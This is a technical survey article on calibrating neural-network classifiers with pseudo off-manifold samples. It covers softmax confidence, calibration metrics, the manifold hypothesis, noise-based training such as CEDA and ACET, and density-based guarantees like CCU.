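# Pseudo Off-Manifold Samples for Calibrating Classifiers

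## Confidence, calibration and the data manifold

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "truck" for photographs or topics for news stories. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class along with their answer. Users tend to treat the largest probability as a measure of how much to trust the answer, but it is often much too high for inputs that belong to none of the classes.

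Training on pseudo off-manifold samples is one attempt to reduce overconfidence. These samples are artificial inputs, or artificial vectors inside the network, that researchers construct to lie away from the real training data. The network still trains on its usual labelled examples, but on the artificial samples it trains towards equal probability for every class. Researchers hope that its low confidence on these samples will carry over to other unfamiliar inputs. The samples range from random pixels to realistic synthetic photographs, but most versions of the method share one training objective, and its mathematics determines much about when the method can work.

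Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard small dataset of handwritten digits, until it misclassified only 0.51% of the test digits. They then gave it handwritten letters, although it had only ten outputs, one per digit. Its average confidence was 0.821 on the letters, compared with 0.991 on the digits. High confidence is justified for a few letters, because a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. That doesn't explain the network's confidence on small grey photographs, which reached 99.60% on one image.

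### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence is the largest of the $p_k$. Suppose a digit classifier gives a score of 5 to "3", 2 to "8" and 0 to the other eight digits. Its confidence is $e^5/(e^5+e^2+8)$, or about 0.91. Doubling every score raises the confidence to 0.997 without changing the order of the classes. The ten probabilities sum to one even when the image isn't a digit. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed the rarity of near-uniform outputs on out-of-distribution inputs to the fast growth of the exponential. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

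A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) wrote this condition as $P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. They compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same photographs. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep one was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that once a network gets almost every training example right, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, and large networks have the capacity to keep doing so.

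The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). One groups the test predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 54 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.90 and the gap is 0.05. The other forty have a confidence of 0.75, and 26 are right, so their accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

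Binning makes ECE easy to compute but somewhat unreliable, because errors within a bin can cancel. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.71 and accuracy 0.80, and the other half have confidence 0.79 and accuracy 0.70, both averages are 0.75 and the bin contributes nothing to ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 0.09. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this cancellation. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), which works with squared gaps, proves that the binned estimate also has a statistical bias that fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test examples. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore deserve some suspicion. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a classifier is useful, since random guessing can reach an ECE of zero, as Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in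 *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*.

The definition of calibration does not work for inputs that belong to no class. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution and, unless stated otherwise, belongs to no training class, like the letters above. Every answer the classifier can give to such an input is wrong, so calibration, taken literally, would require a confidence of zero. But the confidence of a softmax over $K$ classes cannot go below $1/K$. Kong and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for this case. The output should be uniform, with $1/K$ for each class, which is the lowest confidence softmax allows.

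### Measures for unfamiliar inputs

Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a test set. The 0.821 for letters is an MMC. A lower MMC is better on OOD inputs, and the minimum with ten classes is 0.1.

Two other measures evaluate how well confidence works as a filter, where inputs above a confidence threshold are accepted and the rest are rejected. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input has higher confidence than a random OOD input. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. On letters, the digit classifier of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.883 and an FPR95 of 0.374, so a threshold that accepts 95% of digits also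 accepts 37.4% of letters.

Two classifiers can have the same AUROC but very different MMC on OOD inputs, as Kong and colleagues show with invented confidences. Both classifiers give two in-distribution inputs confidences of 0.90 and 0.95. The first gives two OOD inputs 0.80 and 0.85, and the second gives them 0.10 and 0.15. Both have an AUROC of 1, because every in-distribution input has higher confidence than every OOD input. The MMC on the OOD inputs is 0.825 for the first classifier and 0.125 for the second.

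AUROC depends only on how a score orders the examples. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that such scores also have the same FPR95. Squeezing all of a classifier's confidences into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 without changing their order would therefore change neither metric. Real classifiers can similarly have a high AUROC while being confident on unfamiliar inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit classifier characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets, the AUROC was 96% while the average confidence on those characters was 86%.

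How much this matters depends on how the output is used. An engineer with enough OOD examples can set the first classifier's threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 and lose nothing. Without such examples, the engineer has to guess, and for the second classifier any threshold between 0.15 and 0.90 works. A perfect AUROC doesn't help a doctor who reads 0.85 as "right 85 times in 100". MMC has the opposite weakness, since a network that outputs 0.1 for everything has the best possible MMC on OOD inputs but is useless. AUROC and MMC are only meaningful together, alongside confidence and accuracy on ordinary test data.

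### The manifold hypothesis

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like random noise. Recognisable digits occupy a tiny part of it, and one can move between them by slanting a stroke, thickening it or closing a loop. The manifold hypothesis, in the version given in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025), is that data in a space of $p$ dimensions lie on or near a smooth surface, the manifold, of much lower dimension $d$. Near any point on the manifold, $d$ coordinates are enough to specify a position on it.

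At each point the surface has a flat approximation, the tangent space, like a tabletop touching a ball. The $d$ independent tangent directions run along the surface, and the remaining $p - d$ directions, called normal, lead straight off it. For digits, the tangent directions correspond to changes a writer's hand could make. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates the difference with an adversarial example, a slight change to an image that an attacker computes to flip the classifier's answer, here from "8" to "2". The part of the change along the estimated manifold darkens white segments of the 8 to open its two loops, as a person would do to turn it into a 2. The part off the manifold is larger and hard to interpret. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports the same pattern on images of printed characters,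 where ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the manifold, while those the attacker confines to it look like real transformations of the character.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the dimension of the data manifold from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Its estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, depending on the number of neighbours used, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose images have 150,528 pixel values each. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used samples from a diffusion model instead and estimated 66 to 120 for the individual MNIST digits. Both MNIST estimates are far below the 784 pixels in each image, but the second is roughly five to seventeen times the first. This uncertainty affects any method that needs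 to know which directions are normal to the manifold.

The manifold hypothesis is disputed, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets fit a single surface poorly and look more like a set of disconnected surfaces with different dimensions. For text, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested the vectors that language models use to represent pieces of words, and rejected the assumption that they form a smooth, regular manifold. The tests do not establish what shape the vectors have instead. "Off-manifold" therefore rests on a working assumption that is fairly well supported for images and less well supported for language.

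### Off-manifold and out-of-distribution

The two terms often appear as if they meant the same thing. They describe different properties, and all four combinations occur. Consider a classifier for photographs whose classes include cats and trucks but no flowers, and take the manifold to be that of natural photographs:

| | Belongs to a training class | Belongs to no training class |
|---|---|---|
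| On the manifold | A clean photograph of a truck | A clean photograph of a sunflower |
| Off the manifold | The truck under a layer of pixel noise | Pure static |

The two off-diagonal cases cause the trouble. A handwritten 7 with speckle on every pixel has left the surface of clean digits, and Pope and colleagues use added noise to raise the dimension of a dataset. It is still a 7, and a good classifier should label it as one. Much of the OOD literature agrees. *COOkeD* (2025) sets out the convention that an input from a known class counts as in-distribution even if its appearance has changed, because the classifier ought to handle it. A uniform target is therefore the wrong label for such an image. The sunflower is the reverse case, since its pixels are ordinary but it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. A method that makes samples by moving away from the photographs in directions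 normal to the manifold will produce many images like the static and few like the sunflower.

Whether an input is off-manifold also depends on which surface is meant. The sunflower lies on the manifold of all natural photographs but off the narrower surfaces that the training classes occupy. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, assume one separate surface per class, with nearly empty space in between. They call for artificial samples both just off these surfaces and on them but outside the region that the data fill, such as a malformed digit. Being rare is also different from being off-manifold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that an input from a thinly populated region of the training distribution, such as a 4 in an eccentric hand, need not indicate any change of distribution.

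OOD inputs also vary in how much they differ from the training data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines near OOD inputs as those from new classes that resemble the training classes in meaning, and far OOD inputs as those from very different classes. In *COOkeD*, near OOD inputs differ only in class, while far OOD inputs also differ in the general look of the images. Under both definitions, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) is near OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, and photographs of house numbers are far OOD. The neighbouring field of open-set recognition works mostly with near OOD inputs. Salehi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe researchers in that field as training on some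 classes of a dataset and holding back the rest as unknowns.

The distinction matters because remedies don't work equally well on both kinds of input. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier before and after outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to have low confidence on a large collection of real, unrelated images. FPR95 fell from 47.9% to 9.6% on house numbers, but only from 60.4% to 54.1% on CIFAR-100. Errors on near OOD inputs may also be the most harmful. Their example is a diagnostic system that confidently classifies a disease absent from its training data as a known one.

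### The shared training objective

Ordinary training contains no term for unfamiliar inputs at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* goes so far as to call OOD detection with supervised models misspecified, with errors that no amount of care removes. Pseudo off-manifold methods respond by adding the missing term. Write $q(y|x)$ for the probability that the network gives to class $y$ on input $x$. The designer chooses a source of artificial samples with density $p_{out}$ and a weight $w$, and minimises

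$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{in}}\bigl[-\log q(y|x)\bigr] \;+\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{out}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, q(\cdot|x))\bigr]$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss on real data, whose density is $p_{in}$. In the second part $U$ is the uniform distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{q(k|x)} = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q(k|x)$$

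The divergence is zero when the output is uniform, and about 1.85 for a ten-class output with 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others. Some methods use a different term. Kong and colleagues maximise the entropy of the output, which is equivalent to minimising the same divergence with its arguments swapped. Hein and colleagues penalise the logarithm of the confidence. All three terms are smallest for a uniform output, but the formula below holds exactly only for the first.

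To find what the objective rewards, suppose the network is flexible enough to produce any output at any point. One can then minimise the loss separately at each $x$. Up to a constant, the contribution of a single point is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \log q(k|x), \qquad a_k = p_{in}(x)\,p_{in}(k|x) + \frac{w\,p_{out}(x)}{K}$$

where $p_{in}(k|x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ given the input. The $q(k|x)$ must sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ for that constraint gives $a_k/q(k|x) = \beta$ for every class, so each $q(k|x)$ is proportional to $a_k$. The $a_k$ add up to $p_{in}(x) + w\,p_{out}(x)$, and so

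$$q(y|x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,p_{in}(y|x) + w\,p_{out}(x)/K}{p_{in}(x) + w\,p_{out}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this result for the same loss with cross-entropy in place of the divergence, which changes the loss only by a constant. Let $\pi(x) = p_{in}(x)/(p_{in}(x) + w\,p_{out}(x))$ be the probability that $x$ is a real example if one draws real and artificial inputs in the proportion 1 to $w$. Written as a mixture, the best output is $\pi(x)$ times the true class probabilities plus $1 - \pi(x)$ times the uniform distribution.

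Take ten classes, $w = 1$, and an input whose correct class has a true probability of 0.99:

| $p_{in}/p_{out}$ at the input | $\pi$ | Best confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The weight $w$ has an effect only through the product $w\,p_{out}$. Where the densities are equal, lowering $w$ from 1 to 1/9 raises the confidence from 0.55 to 0.90.

The mixture adds the same amount to every class, so the most probable class stays the same. In the ideal case, the extra term lowers confidence without reducing accuracy. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, make this point about a model that builds in the mixture using explicit estimates of both densities, whereas the methods above rely on training to approximate it.

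The uniform target is ambiguous, however, as Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate with euro coins. Each one-euro coin has a national side and a side common to all countries. A classifier that names the issuing country should give every country equal probability when shown the common side, because that side doesn't identify the country. If training also uses uniform targets on poker chips, the classifier will give equal probabilities there too. Its confidence then cannot distinguish the common side of a coin from a poker chip, but an extra output class for "none of these" could.

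Samples that overlap the real data make the classifier under-confident on that data. If the ratio in the table were 9 across the whole test set, the classifier would be right 99% of the time at a confidence of 0.90, for an ECE of about 0.09. Kong and colleagues saw this effect with a language model. Their method perturbs real examples by a fixed distance, and the ECE rose sharply when they made that distance too small. They attributed the rise to samples that lay too close to the manifold.

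Away from the bulk of the data, confidence falls wherever the artificial samples are dense relative to the real examples, even if both are scarce. This is useful in the empty space around the data, but it also means that the classifier loses confidence in unusual members of a known class before typical ones. An oddly written 4, for example, lies where $p_{in}$ is already small, so a few artificial samples nearby are enough to lower the classifier's confidence in it.

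Where both densities vanish, the formula is zero over zero, so the loss places no constraint on the output and the network extrapolates. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing a $p_{out}$ that covers the entire input space, which uniform random pixels formally do. But they also show that telling real images from uniform noise is equivalent to estimating the density of the real images, which has worked poorly for OOD detection. They think it unreasonable to expect that training against static will teach a network much about photographs of other classes. They also caution that training may approach the ideal minimum described by the formula extremely slowly, and that the network's own tendencies shape the result in the meantime. One such tendency, proved by Hein and colleagues, is that standard networks become arbitrarily confident far from the data in almost every direction. If a classifier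 trained on digits and static is shown a letter, which resembles neither, its confidence depends largely on extrapolation.

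## Noise images and low confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that when a classifier uses the ReLU, a common activation function, its confidence eventually rises towards 1 as an input moves away from the data. To counter this, they proposed training on images of noise, which requires no outside data. This works almost perfectly on noise and well on some real images, but has no effect on others.

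### Why confidence rises far from the data

A neural network alternates linear steps with an activation function. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of linear steps, which collapses into a single one:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of $K$ scores, $V$ is a matrix with one row per class, and $a$ is a vector of constants. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. There are finitely many patterns, so the network is piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of finitely many linear pieces that join without gaps. Convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLUs, and max or average pooling preserve this property.

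According to the theorem, for almost any input $x$, the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as the number $\alpha$ grows. The proof has four steps.

1. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one of them for good.
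2. In that last region, the score of class $k$ at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. Every score therefore changes at a constant rate.
3. One class, $k^*$, has the highest rate. Two classes can tie, but if no two rows of $V$ are identical, this happens only for a set of inputs with zero volume.
4. The confidence in class $k^*$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*} e^{\alpha\langle v_k - v_{k^*},\,x\rangle + a_k - a_{k^*}}}$$

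Every exponent goes to minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum vanishes and the confidence tends to 1.

Consider a one-dimensional example in which two classes have scores $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = 0.5x + 1$. The two classes are equally likely at $x = 2$. Suppose the training data end at $x = 4$, where the confidence in class 1 is 0.73. The confidence rises to 0.98 at $x = 10$ and 0.9999 at $x = 20$, although the classifier has no more evidence there than at $x = 4$. Confidence stops growing with distance only if the two slopes are equal. With $f_2(x) = x - 1$, for example, the gap between the scores is always 1 and the confidence is 0.73 everywhere. In a network, equal slopes correspond to identical rows. Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have these, and they know of no way to enforce the condition during training.

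Rescaling the output doesn't help either. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides every score by the same constant. If we divide the scores above by 2, the classifier still reaches a confidence of 0.9999, but at $x = 38$ instead of $x = 20$.

Other kinds of classifier behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its scores from bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

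$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and the output is nearly uniform. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Hein and colleagues showed that every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 at distances of about 2.2 or more.

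The ReLU theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1, multiplying a photograph by 20 no longer gives a valid image, and a ray may leave the range of valid images long before the confidence gets high. The theorem also concerns only the distance created by scaling an input up. A photograph of a flower is unfamiliar to a classifier of cats and trucks, but not because it has been scaled up. The theorem explains why nothing in a ReLU network lowers confidence far from the data, but it doesn't determine the confidence on the flower.

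### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried two training methods. One, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), uses the shared objective with noise images as the artificial samples and the logarithm of the confidence as the penalty. Half of the noise images are training images with randomly shuffled pixels, and the other half are uniformly random pixels. The program then blurs each image with a Gaussian filter of random width to give it some large-scale structure, and stretches the contrast to fill the range from 0 to 1. Each training batch contains as many noise images as real ones.

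CEDA lowers confidence at the noise images themselves, but it might leave confident spots right beside them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore looks for the worst point near each noise image $z$ and applies the penalty there:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log q(y_i|x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{out}}\Bigl[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log q(k|u)\Bigr]$$

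The condition under the first maximum defines an $\ell_\infty$ ball, in which each pixel may change by up to 0.3. To find the point with the highest confidence, the training program takes 40 small steps in the direction that raises confidence most, and moves the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. The ball could contain a real training image, which would make the two parts of the loss conflict, but the chance of this is close to zero for a random noise image.

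The table gives the results for classifiers that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the MMC, followed by the AUROC. SVHN is the house-number dataset. For adversarial noise, an attacker shifts noise images within the 0.3 ball to raise the confidence, using 200 steps instead of the 40 in training.

| Test inputs | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.800 / 0.850 | 0.327 / 0.978 | 0.263 / 0.981 |
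| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 / 0.856 | 0.761 / 0.850 | 0.764 / 0.852 |
| Classroom photographs | 0.738 / 0.872 | 0.735 / 0.864 | 0.745 / 0.858 |
| Noise | 0.825 / 0.827 | 0.100 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.985 / 0.032 | 0.112 / 0.999 |

The training did not reduce accuracy. The test error was 8.87% for both the plain and the CEDA classifier and 8.44% for ACET, and the MMC on CIFAR-10 itself stayed at about 0.95.

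CEDA gave the lowest possible confidence on fresh noise, but an attacker starting from the same noise could raise its confidence to 0.985. The low-confidence region was apparently a set of small pockets, and ACET largely closed the gaps between them. ACET also lowered the confidence on ordinary adversarial examples, made from real CIFAR-10 images, from 1.000 to 0.633. But the AUROC on those was only 0.512, so confidence separated them from clean images about as well as chance.

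ACET's results on real images are uneven. It lowered the plain classifier's FPR95 from 78.3% to 11.8% on house numbers, but only from 71.5% to 71.1% on CIFAR-100. The failure on classrooms is more surprising, because classrooms look nothing like the cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues attribute it to classroom photographs having the same kinds of edges and textures as CIFAR-10 images. House numbers may be easier because they consist largely of smooth patches of colour, as blurred noise does.

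The benefit also depends on the training data. When Hein and colleagues trained on house numbers and tested on images of classrooms, the MMC was 0.722 for the plain classifier and 0.148 for ACET. ACET lowered a digit classifier's MMC from 0.654 to 0.239 on small pictures of clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. Noise seems to help most when the real data are simple and the unfamiliar inputs differ from them in texture as well as content.

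Even the improvement on house numbers may be fragile. Meinke and Hein later trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ACET around uniform noise images and measured an AUROC of 0.828 against SVHN, worse than the 0.958 of their plain classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, noise training improved the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.846. Their network and noise were not identical to those of the first study, but a method is hard to rely on when it helps in one set-up and hurts in a similar one.

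To check whether ACET training had removed the effect in the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%, repeating this 10,000 times for each classifier. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with the plain classifier and 45.3 with ACET. It rose from 1.5 to about $3\times10^{15}$ for MNIST and from 28.1 to 49.8 for SVHN, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. High confidence was always reachable, as the theorem requires, and training at most increased the factor needed to reach it.

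ACET helped more when the researchers clipped the magnified noise back to valid pixel values, between 0 and 1. The plain CIFAR-10 classifier was then more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images, and the ACET classifier on 3.4%. The ACET classifier for SVHN was still that confident on 50.2%.

### A guarantee from explicit densities

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem, and named an RBF-style guarantee for neural networks as an open problem. Meinke and Hein supplied one with a model they call Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It leaves the ReLU network as it is and corrects the output afterwards. If $s(y|x)$ is the network's softmax probability for class $y$, the corrected probability is

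$$\hat q(y|x) = \frac{\hat p_{in}(x)\,s(y|x) + w\,\hat p_{out}(x)/K}{\hat p_{in}(x) + w\,\hat p_{out}(x)}$$

This has the same form as the optimum of the shared loss, but the two densities are now explicit functions inside the model. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps with adjustable centres and widths. Meinke and Hein train the network and the mixtures together by maximum likelihood, with $w = 1$. They measure distance between images after rescaling by the covariance of the training data, so a change counts for more in directions where real images hardly vary.

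The mixtures allow a guarantee because a Gaussian's behaviour far from its centre is known exactly. The guarantee requires every Gaussian in $\hat p_{out}$ to be wider than every Gaussian in $\hat p_{in}$. Wider Gaussians decay more slowly, so far enough from the data $\hat p_{out}$ outweighs $\hat p_{in}$, however confident the network is.

A one-dimensional example with two classes shows why the condition is necessary. Put one bump of each kind at zero, and let the network's softmax confidence be 1 everywhere, the worst case. The corrected confidence is then:

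| $x$ | In-width 1, out-width 2 | In-width 2, out-width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.998 |

If the out-widths are smaller than the in-widths, the correction restores the behaviour it was meant to remove. Training can move the widths in that direction, so after every update the program resets any out-width that has fallen below twice the largest in-width.

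Under this condition, Meinke and Hein prove that for any small tolerance $\epsilon$ there is a distance beyond which no class gets a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$. One can calculate this distance using the training points and the mixtures' centres, widths and weights. They also prove an upper limit on the confidence anywhere within a given radius of any point.

Meinke and Hein used the second result to test other methods. Around each of 200 uniform noise images, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum, or 11% for ten classes, and attacked the other methods inside it. An attack succeeded if it found an image on which the classifier was more confident than on the median real test image. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded in all 200 balls against both plain training and outlier exposure. They never succeeded against CCU, or against ACET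 when its training started from real photographs. When ACET's training started from noise images, attacks succeeded in 64.5% of the balls. These balls are much larger than the 0.3 neighbourhoods used in that training and barely overlap with them, so the training covered little of the region attacked.

The guarantee applies only to inputs that are far from the data in rescaled pixel distance. This leaves out most of the inputs a deployed classifier is likely to meet, such as a photograph of an unknown animal. On ordinary detection tests, CCU did about as well as outlier exposure, from which it took its outside data, a collection of 80 million small web images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.942 for CCU, 0.953 for outlier exposure and 0.873 for the plain classifier. CCU's gain over plain training seems to come from the real images, since outlier exposure achieves a similar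 gain without a density model.

CCU's confidence was also below 11%, the limit it guarantees for the noise balls, on 5.29% of the CIFAR-10 test images, although Meinke and Hein checked that none of the certified balls contained a training or test image. The correction never changes which class comes first, and the test error was 5.8%, against 5.6% for the plain classifier. Gaussian mixtures describe photographs crudely. More powerful density models might do better, but nobody had a way to control their values far from the data, which the proof requires.

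### When ordinary confidence is informative

The theorem suggests that plain softmax confidence should be useless on unfamiliar inputs, yet the plain CIFAR-10 classifier above had an AUROC of 0.850 on house numbers. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) try to explain the discrepancy in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They object that scaling an input is a poor model of unfamiliarity. Scaling is the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions, but scaling an image amounts to making it brighter, and it isn't clear that a very bright 7 should count as an outlier.

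Their explanation rests on the last layer of the network. Let $z$ be the vector that enters it. Each class has a weight vector, and in a well-trained network these vectors have similar lengths and spread out evenly. Confidence then depends on the length of $z$ and on how closely it points towards some class. Pearce and colleagues give a simplified formula:

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\|z\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\max_i\cos\theta_i\right)}}$$

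Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between $z$ and the weight vector of class $i$. With ten classes, a vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give a confidence of 0.9996, while a length of 4 and a cosine of 0.5 give 0.56.

Unfamiliar images tend to produce the second kind of vector. Training makes the network respond to features that distinguish the classes, and an unrelated image has few of them or has them in odd combinations. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black and white pixels and ran it on more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained recognisable traces of digits.

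The even spread of the weight vectors also mattered. When the researchers froze the last layer with the vectors unevenly spread, accuracy stayed at about 99.5%, but the network became much worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

They also investigated why softmax confidence sometimes fails. They trained networks on five image datasets and tested each network on the other four. The average AUROC was 88.4% with the entropy of the output as the score, and 92.6% with an estimate of how densely the training data fill the region around $z$. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to extrapolation, where $z$ lands in an empty but confident region. They attribute the remaining 7.4-point gap to 100% to feature overlap, where an unfamiliar image and a training image produce nearly the same $z$. That split depends on the density estimate being accurate, since any error in it would count as overlap.

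If the attribution is right, extrapolation far from the data is the smaller part of the problem on these benchmarks. Overlap would also help explain why noise training did not help on CIFAR-100. Noise images lack the fur and wheels that make an unknown animal or vehicle resemble a known one, so training on them does little to help the network separate the two.

Low confidence far from the data doesn't make the probabilities trustworthy. Pearce and colleagues state that their results don't address calibration or adversarial examples. They used unrelated datasets as the unfamiliar data.

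### Newer networks and newer methods

Many recent networks fall outside the theorem's assumptions, because they often use smooth activations such as the GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU, and include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard mean and spread. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that the theorem does not transfer automatically to smooth activations. The output of a GELU network they measured diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

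Layer normalisation has a larger effect. If an input is large enough, doubling it roughly doubles the values in the next layer, and normalisation cancels the doubling. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network, trained to convergence, bounded everywhere. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their experiments on small real networks, the ordinary networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones levelled off.

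This weakens the ReLU result but does not solve the problem of overconfidence. The theory is about regression, and a bounded score can still be large. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.99995. The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalisation can reach the minimum training loss with weights that allow unbounded outputs.

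Once confidence is near 1, it also stops indicating how far an input is from the decision boundary. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) makes this point about conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible classes rather than a single class. The top probability changes with its own logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. If confidence is already near 1 at distance $d$ from the boundary, an input at $10d$ gets practically the same confidence.

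The idea behind CCU also appears in models that estimate density from a network's internal features instead of from pixels. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem from NatPN, an earlier model. The theorem uses the same lemma about rays as the ReLU result but reaches the opposite conclusion. Along almost any ray the network's features grow without limit, so under mild conditions the estimated density at those features falls to zero, as does the model's evidence for any prediction. Feature overlap is still a problem, because an unfamiliar input that has the same features as a training example also gets the same density.

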